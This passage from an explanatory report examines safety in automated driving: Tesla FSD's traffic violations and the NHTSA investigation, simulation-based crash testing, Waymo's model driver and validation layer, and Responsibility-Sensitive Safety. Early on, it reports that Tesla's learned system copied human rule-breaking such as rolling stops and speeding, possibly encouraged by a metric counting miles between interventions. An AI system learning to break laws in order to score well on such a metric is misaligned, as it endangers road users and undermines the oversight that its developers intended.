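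Training data selection can even favour illegal driving. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former labelers. Some of them said Tesla had told them to ignore signs forbidding U-turns or right turns on red. One former worker, quoted in *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024), thought the aim was for the car to drive like a human, not like "a robot that's just following the rules". These are workers' accounts, and they don't show how much the instruction affected the finished system.

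Tesla's main measure of progress may also have encouraged rolling stops. Isaacson reports that Musk told the team to maximise the miles driven between human interventions. In the April 2023 test, Musk intervened by pressing the accelerator when the car yielded too readily at a four-way stop. Drivers who normally roll through stop signs are unlikely to intervene when the car does the same, but they may well press the accelerator when it stops and waits.

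### The investigation into red lights and wrong-way driving

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It counts 58 incidents, 44 of which came from complaints. Fourteen of the 58 involved a crash or fire, and 23 people were injured, none fatally. The main types of violation were:

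| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege several of these, so the rows can't be added together. In all six red-light crash reports, the car entered the intersection on red and was then in a crash with other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address it there.

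The figures don't give a failure rate, because drivers who brake in time may never file a complaint, and the complaints that are filed remain unverified until someone checks the car's data.

NHTSA is also asking whether a supervising driver had a realistic chance to intervene. Some cars reportedly moved into an opposing lane with little warning, and others stopped completely at a red light and then drove through it. A driver whose car has stopped at a red light has little reason to expect it to move.

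By 3 December 2025, the number of complaints had risen to 62. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and covering what the system perceived, planned and showed the driver, and what the driver did. CBT News' *Tesla gets extension in federal probe of Full Self-Driving violations* reports that NHTSA extended the deadline from January to 23 February 2026.

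In May 2026, a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026) listed the case among four active NHTSA investigations into Tesla's driver assistance. Since then, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or moved it to the next stage, an engineering analysis. A separate investigation, into how FSD performs in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, reached that stage in March 2026.

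### How much of this comes from imitation

NHTSA's documents don't establish that FSD runs red lights because it learned from people who do. They cover every version of FSD, including those with hand-written rules, and their public counts don't separate the versions. Some complainants said that the car's display showed the wrong colour for the traffic light, which suggests that the car misperceived the light. In its December letter, NHTSA also asks about conflicts between the car's map and its cameras, so the map is another possible cause.

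Imitation explains some violations better than others. Rolling stops and speeding are common human habits that a network could easily copy. Far fewer people wait at a red light and then drive through while it is still red, or turn into a road past a wrong-way sign, and labelers would presumably reject such recordings, so these incidents look more like mistakes than copied habits. The timelines that NHTSA requested could show which part of the system was at fault, but the network's design and training data are not public.

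In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey ran a stop sign and hit a car that was turning left, killing its driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in its report to NHTSA but redacted key details. The public record doesn't show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, so the crash can't be attributed to the end-to-end planner. When NHTSA opened its investigation three months later, it counted no deaths, so it evidently had not included this crash.

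### Strict legality and the flow of traffic

The case for always obeying the law is strongest when perception might be wrong. The Drive pointed out that the rolling-stop function depended on the car correctly recognising everything relevant at the junction. If the car missed a cyclist, it would treat the conditions for a rolling stop as met and keep moving. A full stop gives the car more time to detect the cyclist, and the cyclist more time to react. Pedestrians also rely on cars to stop, and should not have to work out whether a particular car has classified the junction as empty. Finally, a company that programs or trains a car to break a law repeats that choice across its whole fleet.

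The opposing argument is that a car that follows every rule can surprise drivers who don't. A driver behind it at a stop sign may expect it to roll through and be unprepared when it stops. On a road where everyone exceeds the speed limit, a car that keeps to the limit forces others to brake or overtake. Breaking a rule is also sometimes safer. Shroff showed Musk a road littered with bins and fallen cones, where the learned planner avoided them by crossing lane lines.

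Tesla makes a version of this argument to European regulators. *Article 39*, a web page supporting its application for approval, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and calls this approach incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation. Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the surrounding traffic. It examined 708 European driving samples in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it.

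That result shows that the car usually kept pace with traffic. Tesla did not compare keeping pace with obeying the limit, so the result does not establish that keeping pace was safer. The argument is weaker still for stop signs, because a following driver has to slow down for the sign anyway and the difference between 2 mph and a complete stop is small. Letting a car cross a lane line to avoid debris seems reasonable, but that does not justify rolling through an empty junction, where stopping takes only a few seconds.

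Critics doubt that Tesla's cars speed only to keep up with traffic. Five former Tesla labelers told Reuters that recordings regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and managers treated this as a low priority. One said that cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". Reuters did not see the recordings, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

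Tesla's broader defence is that FSD reduces crashes. It reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features, but acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the drive. Traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that drivers often avoid using such systems in complicated traffic, and that Tesla's figures are for a human and FSD driving together. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the company's safety statistics "misleading and incomplete". Even if FSD reduces crashes, it might reduce them further by stopping at stop signs and keeping to speed limits.

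A petition also alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, which use an automated driving system instead of a Level 2 one, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition, dated 9 October, covers about 1,000 vehicles and cites three videos but no crashes. NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition.

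## Simulated emergencies: finding rare crashes and comparing with a model human driver

The failures in NHTSA's Tesla files came to light because they happened on public roads. Developers would rather find such failures beforehand, but crashes are rare. Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan write in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) that showing that an automated car is as safe as a human driver would take at least hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving.

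Simulating emergencies saves testers from waiting for them to happen on the road. Testers use the simulations to estimate a crash rate, find faults, or compare a car with a model of a good human driver. A test built for one of these purposes usually can't serve the others.

### Making crashes common, then correcting for it

The Michigan method uses importance sampling. As in Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware, the tester makes dangerous behaviour more common than it is in real traffic, then corrects for this by reducing the weight of each resulting crash by the same factor.

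Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, another driver cuts in and brakes hard. The planner crashes in a fifth of those encounters and in no others, so its true crash rate is $0.0001\times0.2=0.00002$. The tester now makes the other driver cut in and brake in half of all encounters. In 1,000 simulated encounters, there will be about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes, a raw crash rate of 10 per cent. But the cut-in was 5,000 times as likely in the test as on the road, so each crash counts as only $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$ of a crash:

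$$\frac{100\times0.0002}{1000}=0.00002$$

In natural traffic, the tester would need about five million encounters to see 100 crashes. The general formula is

$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if not, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of that run in natural traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if the test can produce every kind of crash that natural traffic can. Suppose drivers also run red lights in one encounter out of 100,000, and the planner always crashes when they do. The true crash rate is then 0.00003, but a test that never includes a red-light runner would still estimate it as 0.00002.

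On a real drive, $p/q$ is a product of ratios, one for each decision by each surrounding driver. If the tester changed every decision, the product would vary enormously between runs, and so would the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore let the background vehicles behave naturally nearly all the time, which keeps most of the ratios at 1. A neural network selects the moments when a background vehicle may do something dangerous and sets the probability that it does.

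The network learns by reinforcement learning, but almost none of its experience is relevant to crashes. "Dense" reinforcement learning removes the irrelevant part. Software estimates at each moment whether the car under test could crash within about a second, discards the moments when it could not, and joins the remaining ones together. In the highway experiments, this removed at least 99.7 per cent of time steps.

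The network's reward is zero unless there is a crash, and crashes with larger weights earn a lower reward. A few heavily weighted crashes would dominate the estimate, so this reward favours tests that give steady estimates over tests that produce as many crashes as possible.

### What the Michigan experiments found

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs among the trained vehicles, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the mix of crash types and the speed differences at impact. This agreement is good evidence that the weighting works, because the researchers checked it against about 234 million simulated runs of natural traffic.

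The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
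| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, and the traffic around it existed only in a simulator synchronised with the track. Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of between 1,000 and 100,000 times, but the upper figure comes entirely from these track tests, and nobody drove 25 million runs on a track for comparison. The estimate from 117 runs is also reliable only if those runs included every important kind of crash, which a narrow margin of error can't show. The researchers saw a related failure in simulation, where the test underestimated the crash rate when the network trained on traffic it was controlling. They used a fixed policy to generate the training traffic instead.

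The method covers other vehicles' movements on roads of different shapes. Covering weather and other conditions would require separate data on how often they occur.

### Searching for failures without a rate

Feng and colleagues also trained a network solely to cause crashes. It controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test, chose one of 33 manoeuvres for each ten times a second, and earned 20 points per crash. In one run, three vehicles surrounded the car and left it nowhere to go.

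In adversarial scenario search, testers look for behaviour by other simulated drivers that makes the planner crash. This can show an engineer that a failure is possible and what leads to it, but it doesn't give a crash rate, because it doesn't account for how rarely real drivers would behave that way. The number of crashes found also depends largely on how thoroughly testers search. A planner with 500 known failures may be safer than one with 50 if testers spent ten times as long searching for the first planner's failures.

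A search that only counts crashes will also collect ones that no driver could have avoided. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 7.7 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, even a perfect planner will hit them, so the collision can't be used to tell good planners from bad ones. The test can still be used to measure how much the car slowed before impact, and testers may also ask whether it should have been travelling more slowly beforehand.

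*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, at a point the car carrying the camera would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. It then compared each model's plan with its plan for the unedited images. With half a second's notice, a car going faster than about 29 km/h can't stop in time by braking at 8 metres per second squared. But the results barely changed when the researchers left out every case in which such braking could not prevent a collision, so unavoidable crashes explain little of the models' performance.

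One study tested six driving models, four built on vision-language models and two on video generators. When a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead, one of the six, ReCogDrive, produced safe plans only 0.4 percentage points more often than if it had ignored the pedestrian. Alpamayo 1.5 had the largest gain in that case, 36 points, on data similar to its training data, but 62 per cent of its plans were still unsafe.

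Poor visibility doesn't explain this, because an ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera images. The two Alpamayo models recognised the inserted pedestrians in their written reasoning, but mostly failed to act on it. This points to planning more than perception. Theodoridis and colleagues then retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that outputs the trajectory, using edited scenes, and it learned to brake hard, even for kinds of object it had not seen in training. (All these tests are open-loop.)

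### Training a planner against learned opponents

Developers can also use adversarial traffic as training data. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) started with Plan-R1, a learned planner with a model that predicts other road users' movements. They adapted this model so that it can make one or two nearby road users behave as attackers. To measure how much each attacker contributed, they reran the scene with that attacker behaving normally.

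The researchers then froze the opponent and trained the planner against it. They added a penalty to discourage the planner from getting worse in normal traffic. Without it, the planner's score on randomly chosen nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic fell from 90.7 to 88.6.

They tested the result on 80 scenarios of their own, built with interPlan's tools. Each includes at least one jaywalking pedestrian, and there are ten scenarios of each type:

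| Scenario type | Plan-R1 | After adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, dense traffic, assertive drivers | 33.30 | 42.02 | +8.72 |
| Straight on, dense traffic, cautious drivers | 33.30 | 42.08 | +8.78 |
| Straight on, dense traffic, mixed drivers | 33.30 | 41.19 | +7.90 |
| Straight on, medium traffic | 26.83 | 34.05 | +7.22 |
| Left turn, medium traffic | 31.17 | 37.95 | +6.78 |
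| Right turn, dense traffic | 43.50 | 50.34 | +6.84 |
| Two pedestrians in succession | 25.18 | 26.12 | +0.94 |
| Left turn, dense traffic | 52.56 | 51.87 | −0.69 |
| All | 34.89 | 40.70 | +5.81 |

The planner improved in seven of the eight types, but Plan-R1 got exactly the same score in the first three, so those three may be nearly the same test. The last two changes are too small to mean much with ten scenarios each. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 45.93 on the same 80 scenarios, so adversarial training narrowed the planner's gap to it but did not close it. On nuPlan's hard set, the trained planner gained 2.6 points in replayed traffic and 1.3 in reactive traffic.

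Stronger attacks are not necessarily better for training. Nie and colleagues compared their opponent with a more aggressive search modelled on an earlier method, KING. That search reduced the planner's reward about 20 times as much, but its background road users had about three times as many collisions. A planner trained on such traffic might learn to cope with behaviour it will never meet.

### NIEON, a driver who never looks away

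Waymo uses its simulated emergencies to ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the collision. Its reference model, NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is never drunk or tired and always looks at the danger. No real driver meets this standard, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

A fixed reaction time would not represent even this driver well. When the car ahead brakes suddenly, an attentive driver reacts quickly. When it slows gradually, the driver needs longer to notice that anything is wrong. Waymo (2022) describes this effect as a longer response to a more slowly developing scenario. The model captures it with a straight line:

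$$\text{response time}=a+b\,(T_2-T_1)$$

Here $T_1$ is when the surprising event starts and $T_2$ is when the evidence for it is complete. Analysts mark both by hand, following set rules, and estimate $a$ and $b$ from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. With made-up values of $a=0.5$ seconds and $b=0.6$, NIEON would respond after 0.62 seconds to an event that unfolds in 0.2 seconds, and after 1.7 seconds to one that takes two seconds.

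NIEON then brakes, reaching its maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in under 0.3 seconds. The simulation also covers braking while swerving left and while swerving right. In its regular tests, Waymo keeps the best of the three outcomes, which gives NIEON an advantage over a person who has to choose a direction in an instant.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares Waymo's system with NIEON in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. The engineering body SAE published the study in April 2026, but its figures are unchanged from 2022, so they describe software that is about four years old.

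The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use the results, reconstructed the 91 crashes that had enough records and where the road had not changed too much. The researchers excluded heavy vehicles, roads with limits above 45 mph and places that Waymo's map did not cover. This left 72 crashes, in which the simulated Waymo car could take the place of a total of 91 road users.

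In 52 of these simulations, the Waymo car replaced the road user whose surprising action had started the crash. It never repeated that action, and there were no collisions. In the other 39, it had to respond to somebody else's action. It avoided 20 of those collisions by driving cautiously beforehand, without any emergency manoeuvre, and in three it was hit from behind. The remaining 16 required hard braking or steering:

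| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk, compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

The simulation of NIEON, the model human driver, started from the position and speed that Waymo's car had reached when the conflict began. The comparison therefore covers only what happened after that point, and NIEON benefits from Waymo's earlier cautious driving.

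A difference of two collisions is weak evidence. If the two drivers were equally good, Waymo would come out ahead in both cases a quarter of the time. Waymo's injury risk was lower in all six conflicts where NIEON crashed, which is somewhat stronger evidence. In all six, a vehicle turned left across the car's path. Waymo did better mainly because it responded sooner, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before impact. The simulation includes perception as well as planning, so we can't tell from the study which of the two made the response faster.

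### The pass mark for a new city

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON, a model human driver, to help decide whether software is ready to drive without a person. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the company ran more than 13,000 scenarios. Nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist, including people stepping out of crowds, jumping from the back of a delivery truck or riding a scooter out of a crossing.

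The scenarios fall into 35 groups. In each group, Waymo's system must have no more collisions or serious-injury events than NIEON. It must also meet this standard across all vehicle scenarios combined, and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. NIEON reacts faster in the pedestrian and cyclist tests, which makes them harder to pass. Waymo reports that its system met the standard, but gives no collision rates for the groups.

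Scenarios in which NIEON always or never crashes add little to the comparison, because the two drivers will usually have the same result. To check that a group has enough useful scenarios, the testers vary NIEON's response time and see whether this changes how often it crashes. If it doesn't, they add more scenarios to the group.

Unlike the scenarios in the Michigan tests, these aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the 13,000 results can't be used to calculate a crash rate. They also don't cover everything that happens on the road. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions that would have followed if a test driver had not taken over, and a quarter were of kinds missing from the scenario library. Waymo added those kinds. The tests leave out any later crash with a third vehicle, such as when another car hits the Waymo car after an emergency stop.

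NIEON is given the car's speed and position, so the standard the software must meet changes when the software does. In one release, Waymo's car braked early for crossing pedestrians, where the previous version had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated collisions, but NIEON's results changed too, and the software still passed. Kusano and colleagues regarded the new behaviour as more conservative. They may be right, but the example shows that software can pass with more simulated collisions than the previous version.

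### Reference drivers in regulation

UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, also uses a model driver to decide which collisions a system should avoid. In its basic model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that a car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels 19 metres before it begins to brake, however suddenly or gradually the other car moves over. Scanlon and colleagues criticise such fixed response times because real ones depend heavily on the situation. But a regulator can check a fixed time more easily, because nobody has to judge when the driver's surprise began.

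The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The act specifies no reaction time or braking force. Its standard is less demanding than NIEON in one way, because a careful driver may still glance at a mirror at the wrong moment. But it is also broader, because a careful driver slows down near a school before any child steps out, whereas NIEON applies only once a conflict has begun. The act became law in May 2024, and the government announced in 2025 that the full system would start in the second half of 2027.

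The international standard ISO 34502 gives an example that combines the two approaches, in which a system must prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver could prevent. Waymo compares its system with its NIEON driver model over groups of scenarios, because it considers beating the model in every variation impractical.

### How far to trust a simulated crash

All these results depend on how realistic the simulated traffic and sensors are. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, October 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can be easier than reality, which hides failures and creates false confidence, or it can have faults of its own, which produce failures that would not happen on the road and waste engineers' time.

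Of the 235 studies, 76 per cent try to reduce the gap, mainly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. About 94 per cent report some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies measure more than one of the things that matter, such as sensor data, vehicle dynamics, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. Even those don't establish which differences change the result of a test. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that more realistic images alone don't ensure that a car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on the road. Song, Hu and colleagues, in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, add that accident datasets contain too few rural hazards and combinations of bad conditions, so some dangers may never appear in simulation.

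The Michigan method's model of natural traffic is the part that most needs to be realistic. "Unbiased" means that the estimate agrees with this model, not necessarily with real roads. In the worked example, if real drivers cut in and brake hard in one encounter in 5,000, rather than the one in 10,000 that the model assumes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and running more tests will not reveal the error.

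Before each new driverless launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests do and the simulated car is usually level with or ahead of the real one, which makes the simulation slightly pessimistic. The track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists because the real car must be able to hit its target safely. The tests therefore don't check the simulator's results for vehicles turning left across the car's path, which caused all four of Waymo's remaining collisions in the 16 conflicts from Chandler.

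## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Waymo's validation layer: checking a learned plan

Simulated emergencies test a planner before it goes on the road. Developers can also put a safety filter in the car that checks every plan just before the car carries it out. If the filter rejects the network's plan, a simpler controller takes over.

Engineers call this a simplex architecture. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that it suits systems containing a black box because the car is safe whatever the network proposes, as long as the checker is right and the simple controller works. Nobody has to prove anything about the network's millions of parameters. But the checker needs a rule for stepping in early enough that the simple controller can still prevent a crash. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can't stop in ten metres, so a checker that rejects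 the plan ten metres from a stationary truck acts too late.

### A rule for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed such a rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Like the Michigan researchers, they thought test driving would take too long. They estimated that showing a car was a thousand times safer than a human driver would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

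Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of mathematical rules for careful driving. The simplest covers one car following another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes to a stop. To avoid a collision, the gap between the cars must be at least

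$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- $b_r$ is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

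The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during it, and the braking figures are 4 metres per second squared behind and 8 in front. Before braking, the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The gap must therefore be $21+60.5-25=56.5$ metres. The table shows how this changes with the assumptions:

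| Assumptions | Rear car before braking | Rear car braking | Front car braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking of 4 behind and 8 in front | 21 m | 60.5 m | 25 m | 56.5 m |
| Braking of 8 for both | 21 m | 30.25 m | 25 m | 26.25 m |
| Braking of 4 and 8, response in 0.3 seconds | 6.1 m | 53.0 m | 25 m | 34.1 m |
| Braking of 4 behind, front car stops instantly | 21 m | 60.5 m | 0 m | 81.5 m |

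When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

The proof that this works is by induction over time. While the gap is safe, the cars are not touching. When the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response keeps them apart until it is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument then applies from there. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so the rear car's assumed braking must be no harder than the front car's. Otherwise, a fast rear car could hit a slower front car while both were still moving, even if its stopping point was behind the front car's.

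### What the braking figures decide

Changing only the rear car's assumed braking cuts the required gap from 56.5 to 26.25 metres. The guarantee holds only if the car can actually brake that hard. Suppose a car follows at 26.25 metres because its software is set for braking of 8 m/s², but worn tyres allow only 4 m/s². If the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car hits it at about 56 km/h.

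The front car may also brake harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres sooner. A car following at 56.5 metres can still avoid it by braking at 4.4 m/s², slightly harder than planned. A car following at 26.25 metres would have to brake at 9.6 m/s², which is near the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

However, a lane carries fewer cars with the larger gap. If every car is 4.5 metres long and drives at 20 metres per second, the lane carries about 2,340 cars an hour with the small gap and 1,180 with the large one. Other drivers will also move into a gap of almost three seconds, and each time the automated car has to drop back.

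Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. The rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake, and the only assumption that never fails is that the front car might stop instantly. That would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values that differ for wet or icy roads.

### Junctions and hidden road users

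RSS extends the same reasoning to other situations, guided by five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. They should treat right of way as "given, not taken", be careful where they can't see far, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

A similar formula covers sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a car can drive alongside another in the next lane.

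At a junction, the required behaviour depends on priority. A car waiting to make an unprotected left turn may creep forward as long as it could accelerate for the response time, brake, and still stop short of the oncoming lane. With the first set of figures above, a car creeping at 2 metres per second needs five metres of room. The oncoming driver has priority but must still brake for a turning car that gets stuck in the junction, if there is enough distance to do so.

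RSS needs more assumptions to handle road users the car cannot see. A car that allowed for a vehicle approaching at any speed from behind every building could never join a main road. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden vehicles stay below some maximum speed, and that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not suddenly jump out. Somebody has to choose these assumptions for each kind of place, and the right choice near a school is not obvious.

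### What the proof covers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantees that a car that always makes the proper response will not be to blame for a collision, provided all the assumptions hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there will be no collisions if all road users follow the rules. They don't promise that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it.

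Avoiding blame is a lower standard than avoiding harm. In one example, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light as a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car can continue at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible, although a cautious driver who saw the pedestrian looking at a phone might have slowed down. Hasuo notes that the rules also settle where a manufacturer's liability ends, a question that has held back the deployment of automated cars.

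Sometimes the rules don't assign blame clearly. Suppose a car follows another at the correct distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. The rear car may then hit the stationary car without having broken any rule. The car that swerved did break a rule, but it wasn't in the collision.

The proof does not cover perception errors, because the formula assumes the measured positions and speeds are correct. In the first example, suppose the front car is really travelling at 10 metres per second but the software measures 20. The rear car then needs a gap of 75.25 metres but keeps only 56.5. If the software misses the front car entirely, the checker cannot apply the rule to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect every object.

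RSS requires the car to try to avoid crashes caused by other people's unlawful or extreme behaviour, such as a driver cutting in recklessly, but doesn't guarantee that the car will succeed.

Finally, RSS doesn't cover situations for which nobody has written a rule. Hasuo explains that each rule covers one kind of scenario and needs its own proof, and that the number of scenarios is huge. In an uncovered situation, the complex controller drives without an RSS rule to check it. This limits what RSS can do for a learned planner, because the planner is most likely to fail in the unusual situations that are hardest to cover with rules.

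### Waymo's planner and its validation layer

Waymo also has a learned planner and a separate checker, but its checker is partly learned too. In December 2025, Waymo described how the system turns sensor data into a plan:

1. A fast network, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and their meaning, along with learned features that have no simple description.
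2. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data.
3. A third network, the world decoder, uses the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and generates trajectories for the car.
4. The onboard validation layer checks those trajectories.

The full-sized networks are too large to run in a car. Waymo uses them as "teachers" to train smaller "student" networks, which do the driving.

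Waymo divides tasks between fast and slow networks according to how much time each task allows. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car. Interpreting a police officer's hand signals at a collision takes longer, but the car can usually wait.

In August 2026, Waymo gave more detail about the validation layer, a separate "AI-based" system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It uses reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

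These two descriptions are hard to reconcile with the usual argument for a checker, that it should be simple enough to verify. A rule against braking harder than the tyres allow can be exact, but no exact rule can determine whether a cyclist is about to turn. A learned judgement can be wrong in ways as hard to foresee as the planner's own mistakes. The layer may still catch many bad plans, particularly if it tends to make different mistakes from the planner.

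Waymo calls the layer independent, but doesn't explain in either account whether it has its own perception. In the 2025 description, the same model that plans the drive also produces the explicit objects that make validation possible, and the world decoder supplies signals for validation. If the layer relies only on those, it can't detect an object that the model missed. Waymo also doesn't explain in either account what the car does after the layer rejects a plan.

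Waymo has not published proof that the layer works, or figures for how often it passes a dangerous plan or blocks a safe one. Its recalls over school buses, closed freeway lanes and flooded roads show that some bad plans have passed the company's checks. Waymo also relies on evidence beyond this layer. In testimony to the US Senate in February 2026, it described 12 methods for judging whether its system is ready, including simulation, track tests and road driving. The acceptance criteria are internal, so outsiders can't check how strict they are.

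### The dispute over pure end-to-end systems

Developers of end-to-end systems argue that adding fixed rules to a learned driver can make it worse. Wayve, a London company, trains one large network for the whole driving task. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, criticises people who want end-to-end AI with hard constraints or safety guarantees, saying such hybrids often "get the worst of both worlds or just add cost and complexity".

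Wayve's head of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, gave a more specific reason in a July 2026 Reuters report by Shirouzu. He said pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict, whereas human drivers "adapt conservatively when they do not know what comes next".

Tesla makes a similar argument. In a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, its software chief, Ashok Elluswamy, writes that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. He also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". A checker usually needs such an interface. If it receives only a list of boxes and speeds, it can't take account of a pedestrian's glance or a driver's wave, although the planner may have used both.

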